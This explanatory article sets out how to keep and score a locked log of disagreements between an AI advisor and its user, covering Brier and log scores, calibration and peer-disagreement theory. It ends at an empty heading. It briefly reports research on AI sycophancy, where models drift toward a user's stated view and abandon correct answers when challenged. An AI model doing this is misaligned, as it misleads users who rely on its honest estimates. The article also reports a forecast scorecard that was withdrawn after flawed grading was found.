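# Scored Track Records of an AI Advisor's Disagreements with Its Users

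## What is a scored record of an AI advisor's disagreements?

A scored record of disagreements is a log of each time an AI advisor and its user gave clearly different probabilities for the same checkable claim, with a grade for both once the outcome is known. The advisor is the AI system that gives advice, and the user is the person or organisation that receives it and makes the decision. The record is meant to help the user judge, from how past disagreements turned out, whether to change course when the advisor objects again, and by how much.

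Take a product manager who has to decide whether to announce a date for a new version of her company's software. She gives 80% to the release shipping on time. Her AI advisor, working from the same project plan and bug list, gives 50%. At 80% she would probably announce the date and at 50% she probably would not, so the disagreement matters to her. She enters it in the log while the outcome is still open:

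| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.0 is on the public download page by midnight on 30 June |
| Date of entry | 1 May |
| Advisor's probability, p | 0.50 |
| User's probability, q | 0.80 |
| Gap between p and q | 0.30 |
| Source that settles the claim | The download page |
| Outcome, y | Empty until the deadline, then 1 (shipped) or 0 (did not ship) |

At the deadline, somebody checks the page, fills in y and computes a score for p and another for q. Nobody may alter p, q or the claim before then. *Grading your own predictions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about keeping such a log for oneself, gives the reason: an author who can edit an old prediction will change it a bit, maybe a few times, and end up convinced that the edited version was their view all along.

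The entry fixes a date and names a source for a similar reason. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two defences that forecasters use when a prediction seems to have failed: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. A manager whose release went out on 3 July might try either defence, but the wording of the entry rules out both.

A scored record covers only the disagreements that somebody can turn into a claim with a deadline, which leaves out some useful objections. In *AI for decision advice*, the research organisation Forethought put high-stakes scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often began a detailed analysis when Forethought wanted them to ask whether the person was approaching the decision in the right way. "You should involve more people before you decide" may be excellent advice, but it doesn't predict an outcome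 that can be checked.

### What a bare objection leaves out

Suppose the advisor had only replied that it disagreed and that the date looked optimistic. It may have noticed that the last four releases all slipped at the same stage of testing. It may also have misread the plan, or it may give the same warning about any proposed date. The manager reads the same sentence in each case, so she cannot tell which explanation is true. She also cannot grade the sentence afterwards, because it is consistent with any outcome. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, "might happen" can stand for a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context.

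She needs to know how much more often the advisor objects before releases that slip than before releases that ship. If it objects three times as often before a slip, Bayes' rule lowers her probability from 80% to about 57%. If it objects equally often in both cases, the objection alone should leave her at 80%. The weight of a disagreement is the fraction of the distance from q to p that her final probability should move. A weight of zero keeps her at 80%, a weight of one half moves her to 65%, and a weight of one moves her to the advisor's 50%.

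With a colleague she would have years of acquaintance to go on. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I’m Wrong* (2026), a personal essay, argues that language models give people fewer signals of this kind. Training, system instructions, the user's own prompts and stored memories all shape a model's answer, and an update can change the model's behaviour while the product name stays the same. (The last point is awkward for a scored record too, since entries from before an update may describe a different advisor.)

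Models also have a known bias called sycophancy, a tendency to shift their answers towards what the user appears to believe. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who want to make you happy in the short term whatever the long-term consequences, and to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 noted that language models repeat back a user's preferred answers. Perez and colleagues also found that larger models did this more often, according to the literature review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

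*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy more sharply, as a change in the model's answer caused by the user's stated belief. Agreement does not count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. To measure the difference, the paper compares the model's preferences on matched versions of each question, one with a user opinion and one with the opinion neutralised. For the same reason, the manager should get the advisor's p before she states her own 80%. If the advisor drifts from 50% to 70% after seeing her number, the log will show a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.30, and most of the disagreement will go unscored.

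The drift can be large. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical queries. In 14.7% of cases, the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Newer models may well do better or worse. The same review also reports that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so a user's impression of an advisor's reliability is a poor substitute for a record.

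When a model is known to be biased towards agreeing with users, its objections should carry more information than its agreement, other things being equal. But an objection can still be wrong, because a mistake or an instruction to play devil's advocate can also outweigh the bias. Finding out how often an advisor's objections are right requires outcomes and a way to grade the objections.

### Grading a probability

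The most common grade is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

It runs from 0 (certain and right) to 1 (certain and wrong), so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

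Log score = ln p if y = 1, and ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Many authors put a minus sign in front so that lower is better for both rules. For the release, the scores come out as follows:

| | Manager (0.80) | Advisor (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the release ships | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if it slips | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Log score if the release ships | −0.22 | −0.69 |
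| Log score if it slips | −1.61 | −0.69 |

The manager's Brier score minus the advisor's is the score difference for this entry, +0.39 if the release slips and −0.21 if it ships.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they actually hold. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let b be the forecaster's belief that the event will happen and p the number they report. They expect the score (1 − p)² with probability b and the score p² with probability 1 − b, so the expected score is

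b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²
= p² − 2bp + b
= (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p = b and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than b makes the expected score worse. If the advisor's information supports 50% but it reports 20% to make the warning more vivid, its expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

The algebra also works if b is the true probability of the event. A forecaster's expected penalty, beyond what chance makes unavoidable, is then the squared difference between their stated probability and b. This interpretation, which concerns accuracy, matters more for an AI advisor, because a language model that answers a manager's question may have no stake in its Brier score, and the score may therefore not motivate it to be honest. If one of two forecasters gives the true probabilities, the score still ranks that forecaster higher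 over a long run.

Some plausible grades lack this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the absolute distance |p − y| as an example. Under that rule the manager, believing 80%, expects a penalty of 0.32 if she reports 80% and only 0.20 if she reports 100%. Everyone would have an incentive to round up to certainty, which would destroy the information the log is meant to collect.

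The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. If the manager had put 99% on a release that slipped, her Brier score would have been 0.98 instead of 0.64, while her log score would have fallen from −1.61 to −4.61. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterward.

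The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. For events that happen 95% of the time, a forecaster who always gives them 99% has a better expected Brier score than one who always gives them 88% (0.049 against 0.052), but a worse expected log score (−0.24 against −0.23). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so people must choose the rule to suit the application. The user should choose the rule for a log of disagreements before the first entry resolves.

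### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People evaluating an AI system's probabilities usually ask about calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives claims an 80% probability, about 80% of them come true.

A forecaster can pass this test without knowing anything about the case at hand. Suppose the manager's company ships 60% of its releases on time. An advisor that answers 60% for every release is perfectly calibrated and no help, because it cannot tell her which releases are in trouble. Its average Brier score is 0.24. Now suppose a second advisor gives 90% to half of the releases and 30% to the other half, and those frequencies also hold. It is equally well calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.15. A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

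Average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Both advisors have a base-rate uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a calibration error of zero. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies in a forecaster's groups spread around the overall base rate. It is zero for the first advisor and 0.30² = 0.09 for the second, whose groups each differ from the 60% base rate by 30 percentage points.

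Brier (1950), who introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. Quoting the 30% base rate every time would have matched the observed frequency but scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are double those of the modern formula.) He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not sufficient to show how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near the extremes. A record of disagreements has a further problem, because an advisor can be well calibrated across all its advice but badly calibrated when it contradicts the user.

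A Brier score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because it depends on how easy the questions were. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, imagines an oracle that advertises a score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster would score that well only on fairly easy questions, ones with true probabilities of roughly 91% or 9%. A log of disagreements includes a baseline because the user has put probabilities on the same claims, and an easy question is easy for both.

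### Where the parts come from

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. He complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters to game the scoring by predicting something other than what they expected. His colleagues tried the new score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and some of them disliked it. Brier attributed this partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with much confidence.

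According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good introduced the log score in 1952, and McCarthy gave the first clear general statement of propriety in 1956. In the 1970s researchers turned these rules into a systematic way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation by Wu (2025), uses proper scoring rules to measure how far people can trust a predictive model when they make decisions with it. The rules can measure this because a proper score can represent the payoff of a rational decision-maker who acts on the forecast, so a better score means better decisions for some class of problems.

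The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied scoring to people whose job is to give opinions. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, so readers could not see a particular pundit's record.

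From 2011 to 2013, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran an open tournament in which five research programmes competed on cumulative Brier scores across more than 200 questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. Each year it moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that these forecasters did not fall back towards the average from one year to the next, although some experts the project had consulted predicted that they soon would because they had been lucky.

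That result comes from the team's own project, and it does not isolate individual skill because the elite forecasters also gained from working with strong teammates. It is still encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a record, because past scores are useful only if they predict performance on future questions.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes to do this at scale for public figures, which it calls reliability tracking. An AI system would collect a person's past public statements, timestamp the specific claims in them, and sort these into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the factual claims against primary sources and the predictions against what happened, and show readers a rating for each type of claim. It could also break the record down by topic, since someone may be reliable on one subject and consistently overpromise on another. A product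 manager would want the same breakdown for an AI advisor, because one that predicts release dates well may predict sales poorly.

Forethought considers the technology more or less feasible today and estimates that assessing one person would cost somewhere between cents and hundreds of dollars. It is less sure how to get people to use and trust the ratings, or how to avoid lawsuits. Two of the design problems it lists also apply to disagreements. The first is how to score vague claims, and its best guess is to take a weighted average over the plausible readings. A log that requires a number and a deadline at the start mostly avoids this problem. The second is gaming, for instance by making only boring claims or deleting old ones that now look wrong. Locking the log prevents only the deletions.

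### Does any assistant keep such a record?

As of October 2026, no deployed AI assistant appears to keep a scored record of its disagreements with its users. A company could be keeping one privately, but none appears to have been published. Several products have some of the components.

Some tools score only the user. *My tool for tracking predictions* describes Guessometer, which lets people log a probability and a date and computes their Brier score over time. In the release example's notation, it records q and y but not p.

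World Monitor, a site that publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and economics, records p and y but not q. In July, its founder published a scorecard covering 32 forecasts in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026). He withdrew the figures in October after an audit. The scoring software had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and graded some on a later probability than the one first published. Habib had promised in the post that no forecast would change after publication. Anyone who relies on such a record needs to be able to check how it was kept, even when the operator seems candid about unflattering results.

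Other products use disagreement without scoring it against the user. Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, sends a query to three models and has a fourth combine the answers. It compares the models' answers with each other but not with the user's own view. According to Thomson Reuters, the product's selling point is that it treats divergence between the models as a sign that the user should slow down.

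Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with voting rights. SKAI had taken part in six board meetings by the time of the fund's *Annual Report 2025*. The board would be a natural place to log disagreements with an AI, but the report's account of SKAI does not mention any scoring of its positions.

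The closest match is a small open-source tool, Ilushin's *ask-the-board* (2026). It puts a decision to a panel of AI personas, each of which gives a stance and a probability for a dated prediction. The software doesn't accept entries with past resolution dates, locks each prediction once the user has created it, and doesn't grade it before its resolution date. The sample entry predicts whether a team will stay with its current database for three months. The "pragmatist" gives 80% and the "skeptic" 35%. The team stays, and their Brier scores are 0.040 and 0.423, respectively.

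These are demonstration data, not a track record. Two features also keep the tool from measuring what the manager wants to know. The skeptic persona has instructions to dissent every time, so only the probability it gives can be informative, not the fact that it objects. The tool also stores the user's prior view as a sentence without a number, such as "leaning toward a dedicated vector DB", so it can show which persona did best but not whether any of them did better than the user.

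## Why score the disagreements apart from the rest of the advice?

An advisor's overall record comes mostly from cases in which its advice changed nothing. If the manager and her advisor give similar probabilities for nine releases out of ten, those nine dominate the advisor's average score, even though she would have made the same decisions about them without it. She has to choose between two views only on the tenth release, and an advisor that scores well overall can still be the one that is usually wrong when they disagree.

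### Who is right, given that they disagree?

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) asks how far you should move towards the view of an imperfect advisor. His answer depends on how likely each of you is to be right, given that you disagree. He calls an advisor your peer on a claim if you think you are both equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree about it. Other philosophers define peers by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias, but Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that these concepts hardly apply to AI systems. Elga's definition mostly avoids this problem because it needs only a probability of error.

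Elga's equal weight view is a rule for how confident to be when an advisor disagrees with you. Your confidence that you are right should match how often you would have expected, before thinking about the issue, to be right in disagreements of that kind. The rule gives both sides equal weight only if you expected each to be right equally often. If you expected the advisor to be right in 70% of such disagreements, you should now think it 70% likely that the advisor is right.

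Elga's argument starts with two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of her own judgement whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements she would expect to have been right in about seventy, so she would conclude that she was the better judge, even though she had only compared her answers with his. Elga finds this absurd and calls it bootstrapping. A manager would make the same mistake if she went through her advisor's old objections and marked as wrong the ones she still disagreed with. The outcomes in her log have to come from a source that doesn't depend on either party's opinion, such as the download page.

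The kind of disagreement matters too. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, you should use your expectation of who would be right on hot days. If you calculate each share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and your friend gets $280, you should use your expectation for cases in which the other person's answer looks insane. Elga also counts both parties' confidence as a relevant circumstance, and a footnote extends the rule from yes/no verdicts to probabilities. In the log's notation, the manager's final probability should be the chance that y = 1 given that the advisor said p and she said q.

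Elga does not explain how to find that number. He says that how to judge an advisor's competence is a huge, domain-specific question, and he sets it aside. A scored record of disagreements is one way to answer it.

### What if one side has simply read the evidence better?

The main reply, from Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, is that the equal weight view lets opinions override the evidence behind them. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person misreads it as 70% and another as 90%. They compare estimates and settle on 80%. The equal weight view, as Kelly interprets it, makes 80% a reasonable belief for both, although neither had a good reason to go above 30%.

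Kelly argues instead for the Total Evidence View, in which a belief should reflect both the original evidence and other people's judgments of it. No one may ignore dissent on this view. Even a mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence when one colleague after another rejects it. But there is no fixed formula for weighing the original evidence against other people's judgments.

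This also gives Kelly an answer to the bootstrapping argument. Elga derives the absurd result from a policy of being 70% confident in every disagreement. Kelly rejects any such policy because the right confidence varies with the evidence in each case. Someone who keeps noticing that a friend's arguments are flimsy can reasonably stop regarding the friend as a peer, without waiting for an outcome.

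Much of this is right for the manager. If the advisor's objection rests on a bug that her team fixed last week, she can discount it whatever the advisor's track record. But Kelly concedes that spotting a friend's bad arguments can feel the same from the inside as dogmatically missing the friend's good ones. The manager can use outcomes to check which she is doing. She could log a third number, her final probability after reading the advisor's reasons. If she is good at judging those reasons, this number should score better over time than a fixed mixture of p and q.

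*Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) raises the narrower objection that, in Elga's framework, a person can reach different conclusions depending on whether she responds to the disagreement before or after taking in other evidence. Recording p and q on the same date at least keeps later news out of the comparison.

### Counting wins

Both sides of a disagreement can be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, and the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. A short course of the drug might be better than either. When the disagreement is about a yes/no claim, exactly one side is right, which makes the arithmetic simple.

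Suppose the advisor answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and the user 85%. How often the advisor is right when they disagree also depends on how often both are wrong. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 questions.

| | Both wrong in 0% | Both wrong in 5% | Both wrong in 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | 800 | 830 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Only the advisor right (wins) | 150 | 100 | 70 |
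| Only the user right (losses) | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Disagreements | 250 | 150 | 90 |
| Advisor's share of disagreements won | 60% | 67% | 78% |
| Wins minus losses | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The advisor's win rate rises from 60% to 78% even though its accuracy never changes. Each extra question that both get wrong removes one win and one loss, which raises the win rate because there are fewer losses than wins.

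Wins minus losses stay at 50, which is 5% of all the questions and equals the difference between 90% and 85%. This always holds. The advisor's correct answers are the ones both got right plus its wins. The user's are the ones both got right plus the advisor's losses. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part:

advisor's accuracy − user's accuracy = (wins − losses) / all questions

If d is the share of questions on which the two disagree, the win rate follows:

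win rate = ½ + (advisor's accuracy − user's accuracy) / 2d

So anyone who knows both accuracies on a set of questions needs only d to work out the win rate, and disagreements can be counted without knowing any outcomes. A tally of wins therefore adds little to two good overall records. But it does save work, because the manager can find the accuracy difference by checking outcomes only where she and the advisor disagreed.

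To learn something new, she has to look at the advisor's confidence. Take the middle column, in which the advisor wins 100 of 150 disagreements. Suppose it won 69 of the 75 in which it was very confident and 31 of the 75 in which it was hesitant. Following it every time would give her 900 correct answers out of 1,000. Following it only when it was confident would give her 913, because she is right in 44 of the 75 hesitant cases. She can't see this difference from the 67% win rate or the overall accuracies.

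### Calibrated overall and wrong in the disagreements

Using the advisor's confidence this way requires its probabilities to be calibrated when it contradicts the user, not only across all its advice.

Suppose an advisor gives each of 100 releases an 80% chance of shipping on time, and 80 do. The advisor is perfectly calibrated. The manager knows something the project plans leave out, such as which teams have just lost their lead engineer. She gives 80 of the releases a 95% chance, and 76 of them ship on time. She gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and 4 of them ship on time. She is also perfectly calibrated.

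| Releases | Advisor | User | Shipped | Advisor's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 95% | 76 (95%) | 15 points too low |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 4 (20%) | 60 points too high |
| All 100 | 80% | 80% on average | 80 (80%) | None |

If only gaps above 0.30 count as disagreements, the log contains just the 20 releases in the second row. The advisor gave each of them an 80% chance of shipping, but only 20% did. A manager who had checked only the advisor's overall calibration might have deferred to it on these releases.

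Always moving halfway to the advisor's number would also hurt her accuracy. Her average Brier score over the 100 releases would worsen from 0.07 to about 0.09, because the advisor's is 0.16. But the example could just as easily have given the extra information to the advisor, and then she would have made the 60-point error instead. Neither party's calibration shows which of them has the extra information.

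### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They consider two or more perfectly calibrated forecasters and a fixed rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or a no. The rule might average the probabilities and round the result, or follow whoever is most confident. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster in every possible situation. The only rules that meet even this weak standard essentially always follow the same forecaster.

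The recipe in the proof produces small counterexamples. Here are 17 cases:

| Cases | Advisor | User | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes |

If we add another 17 cases with the advisor's and user's numbers swapped, the advisor and the user are both perfectly calibrated over the 34 cases. For example, the advisor gives 80% to 15 cases, of which 12 happen, and 40% to 5 cases, of which 2 happen. If each rounds their own probabilities to yes or no, each makes five mistakes. Following whoever is more confident produces six mistakes, and so does averaging the two numbers and rounding. Both rules give a yes whenever one party says 80% and the other says 40%, and in all six of those cases the answer is no.

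A log would show the user how the 80%-against-40% cases turned out, and the user could then answer no to them and make no mistakes at all. Peng and colleagues draw the same practical lesson. Methods that combine forecasts successfully tend to rely either on independent errors or on learning how the forecasters behave together. Nobody can generally ensure that a person and an algorithm err independently, so guaranteeing a successful combination requires data on both parties' predictions and the outcomes, which are the p, q and y recorded in the log.

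The theorem allows one exception. It is safe to follow a calibrated forecaster who gives exactly 0% or 100%, since nothing the other party believes can change a certainty. The paper compares this to the automated line calls in tennis. A prediction of 95% does not qualify, and a language model's "100%" qualifies only if the model is never wrong when it gives that answer.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that calibration cannot rule out harm from averaging, not that averaging usually does harm. It also depends on grading yes/no answers. Under the Brier score, the average of p and q never scores worse than the average of the two parties' scores, so it cannot do worse than the weaker party. In the 80%-against-40% cases, the average of 60% scores 0.36, compared with 0.64 and 0.16 for the two parties. A user with no record at all could therefore defend averaging her forecast with the advisor's,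 although she may become less accurate, as the 100 releases showed.

### When higher confidence should mean less trust

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a related problem in which a user has her own confidence in an outcome, sees an AI classifier's confidence in it, and decides whether to act. They make the sensible assumption that, all else equal, she never becomes less willing to act when either confidence rises and neither falls. They prove that in some situations no user who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the outcome occurs more often when her own confidence is higher.

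An invented example shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of releases that ship out of 100.

| | User optimistic | User doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor says 60% | 95 | 25 |
| Advisor says 80% | 80 | 80 |

The advisor is calibrated, since 120 of the 200 releases it gives a 60% chance of shipping do ship, as do 160 of the 200 it gives an 80% chance. Perhaps it gives 60% when the plan contains little information and the manager's own knowledge settles whether the release will ship, and 80% when the plan already covers everything she knows. Suppose she announces a date only if the release has at least a 90% chance of shipping. When she is optimistic, she should announce if the advisor gives 60%, because her knowledge raises the chance above 90%, and hold back if it gives 80%, because her optimism adds no new information. Hardly anyone would guess that policy, and a manager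 who did might well distrust it.

The paper's remedy is a property called human alignment, which requires that the frequency of the event never fall when one party's confidence rises and the other's does not fall. If the classifier has this property, some sensible policy is also the best one. If it has the property only approximately, the loss from following the best sensible policy is at most proportional to the size of the violation. The result assumes a yes/no outcome, a user whose confidence falls into a few distinct levels, and a payoff that is higher when her decision matches the outcome. Across four tasks in which people had a classifier's help, better alignment seemed to go with better decisions, but the tasks may have differed in other ways.

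### Calibration within subgroups

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration within each level of the user's confidence, as well as overall, is sufficient for human alignment. This is a form of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a fairness standard to prevent a model from being accurate on average but badly wrong about particular groups of people.

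Their basic procedure groups the cases by the user's confidence and then by the advisor's. It finds a group where the advisor's probabilities don't match the observed frequency, shifts them, and repeats until every group is close enough. For the 100 releases, it would change the advisor's 80% to 95% where the manager said 95%, and to 20% where she said 20%. This would remove all the disagreement, because this advisor had no information that she lacked.

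The correction uses q, which the advisor should not see before it gives p, but separate software can make the correction afterwards and leave the original p in place. Getting enough data is harder. Five levels for the user and ten for the advisor make 50 cells, so a log of 200 disagreements would average four entries per cell. Fitting a recalibration curve across the cells needs fewer entries, but it assumes that neighbouring cells behave alike.

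The user also has to decide which subgroups to check. A new disagreement might belong to "release dates", "large gaps" and "the advisor is more pessimistic", and the advisor may have a different record in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) defines the group by the disagreement.

The procedure starts with two models that give probabilities for the same population. If the models differ substantially on many cases, their average predictions also differ on some large group of those cases. The observed frequency in that group cannot match both averages, so at least one model is wrong. The procedure shifts the wrong model's predictions for the group until their average is right, and then looks for another such group.

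For the 100 releases, the procedure might start with the 20 on which the advisor said 80% and the manager said 20%. Four of them shipped, so the advisor's predictions move down by 60 points. Shifting a group's predictions to the right average lowers the overall Brier score by the group's share of the cases times the square of the shift. Here that is 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, so the advisor's score falls from 0.16 to 0.088. The predictions for the other 80 releases then move up by 15 points, which lowers the score to 0.07, the same as the manager's. Each shift lowers the score by at least a minimum amount, and the score cannot go below zero, so the procedure must stop after a limited number of rounds. By then the two sets of predictions agree closely on almost every case.

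Roth and colleagues conclude that two parties who accept the same data cannot agree to disagree. The amount of data they need depends on how closely their models should agree, not on how complicated the models are. But the theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one stable population and that each party will apply a correction wherever it is due. Updates to the advisor break the first assumption, and a manager may not revise her own habits as the second requires.

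Any finite amount of data will leave a few disagreements unsettled. The paper suggests spending more on these, for example by sending them to a panel of experts, which is affordable because they are rare. Pozzi and colleagues describe a similar proposal in medicine, in which a second doctor gives an opinion when the AI system and the first doctor disagree. They consider it too schematic as a general rule, but it may suit the cases that a track record cannot settle.

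The procedure also guarantees agreement but not truth. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of rain every day already agree, even if someone with better information could name the rainy days in advance. A log of disagreements cannot detect such shared errors. The advisor and user in the earlier table make the same mistake on 80 of 1,000 questions, and none of those questions is among their 90 disagreements.

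## How is a single disagreement scored?

The score difference, which is the user's Brier score minus the advisor's, is positive when the advisor did better. It simplifies to a product of two factors:

(q − y)² − (p − y)²
= q² − 2qy + y² − p² + 2py − y²
= 2y(p − q) − (p² − q²)
= (p − q)(2y − p − q)

The y² terms cancel because both parties forecast the same event, as *The problem with the Brier score* points out for any two forecasts. The first factor is the size of the disagreement, with a sign for its direction. The second is positive if the event happens and negative if it doesn't, so the advisor gains whenever it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the user did.

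For the release, the advisor said 50% and the manager said 80%, so the first factor is −0.30. The second factor is −1.30 if the release slips and +0.70 if it ships on time. Multiplying the factors gives the +0.39 and −0.21 found earlier. The advisor gains more from a slip than it loses from an on-time release because the manager thought a slip was unlikely.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the same formula to compare AI agents with the prediction market Polymarket, and calls the result the Alpha Score. The market price replaces q. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12.

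### What the score difference measures

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that even the true probabilities have an expected Brier score above zero when outcomes are uncertain. If the release really has a 50% chance, a forecaster who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and the manager has an expected score of 0.34. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared 0.25 and leaves the 0.09 that is due to her error.

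To get the expected score difference in general, replace y with the true probability b:

expected score difference = (p − q)(2b − p − q) = (q − b)² − (p − b)²

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, use this identity to compare earthquake models. On average, the party whose number is closer to the truth comes out ahead. Three cases follow directly:

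- If the advisor's figure is the true probability, the expected difference is (p − q)².
- If the user's figure is, it is −(p − q)².
- If the truth lies halfway between them, it is zero.

For the release, these come to +0.09, −0.09 and 0. The advisor's estimate doesn't have to be exactly right for its expected score to be positive. If the true chance is 60%, its expected score is +0.03, because its estimate of 50% is closer to 60% than the user's 80% is.

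A single result is weak evidence of who was closer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the standard deviation of the score difference is twice the gap times √(b(1 − b)), where b is the true probability. If b is 50%, the standard deviation for the release is 0.30, more than three times the expected gain of 0.09. Doubling the gap would double the standard deviation but quadruple the expected gain of an advisor that was right, so large disagreements are more informative than small ones.

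Percentage improvement doesn't work for scoring single entries, though meteorologists use it with averages over many forecasts, dividing the forecaster's score by a baseline score. If the release slips, the advisor's 0.25 is a 61% improvement on the manager's 0.64, but if it ships, the same 0.25 is 525% worse than her 0.04. An advisor that correctly put the chance at 50% would therefore average about −232%.

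Scoring several advisors against each other can also rank them wrongly. Seismologists have ranked earthquake models with a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats the models' forecasts as bets for a shared pot. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score ranks two models correctly on average but can fail with three or more. If the other models mostly overstate a risk, a model that understates it can outscore one that gives the true probability. A user with three advisors should compute a separate score difference between herself and each advisor.

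### The log version

The log score also gives a difference, this time the advisor's score minus the user's, since higher is better:

log score difference = ln(p/q) if y = 1, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if y = 0

| | Brier difference | Log difference |
|---|---|---|
| Release slips | +0.39 | +0.92 |
| Release ships on time | −0.21 | −0.47 |
| Expected, if 50% was right | +0.09 | +0.22 |
| Expected, if 65% was right | 0 | +0.02 |
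| Expected, if 80% was right | −0.09 | −0.19 |

The break-even point moves from 65% to about 66%. When the advisor's figure is the true probability, the advisor's expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) derives the same quantity as the expected reward of an honest forecaster who is paid for improving on the previous forecast.

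*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that the Brier score penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, while the log score penalises the more cautious error less. If an event has a 90% chance, forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same expected Brier score. The 85% forecast has a better expected log score, because the 95% forecast is penalised more heavily if the event doesn't happen.

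Brier and log scores differ greatly for rare events. Suppose the advisor gives a 2% chance of a serious data breach this year, and the manager gives 0.1%. If the breach happens, the advisor's log difference is +3.0, but its Brier difference is only +0.04, a tenth of the Brier difference from one late release. Warnings about rare disasters therefore barely affect a Brier record, so a user who wants to judge those warnings would learn little from it.

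Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence may put lives at risk, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. They calculate that if the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%.

The log score has the opposite problem, because without a limit, one wrong forecast made with complete certainty can decide the whole record. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform restricts yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps any single log difference within about 6.9 of zero. For ordinary claims such as release dates, the Brier difference is more convenient because it always lies between −1 and +1, even without a limit on forecasts.

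### Why counting wins misleads

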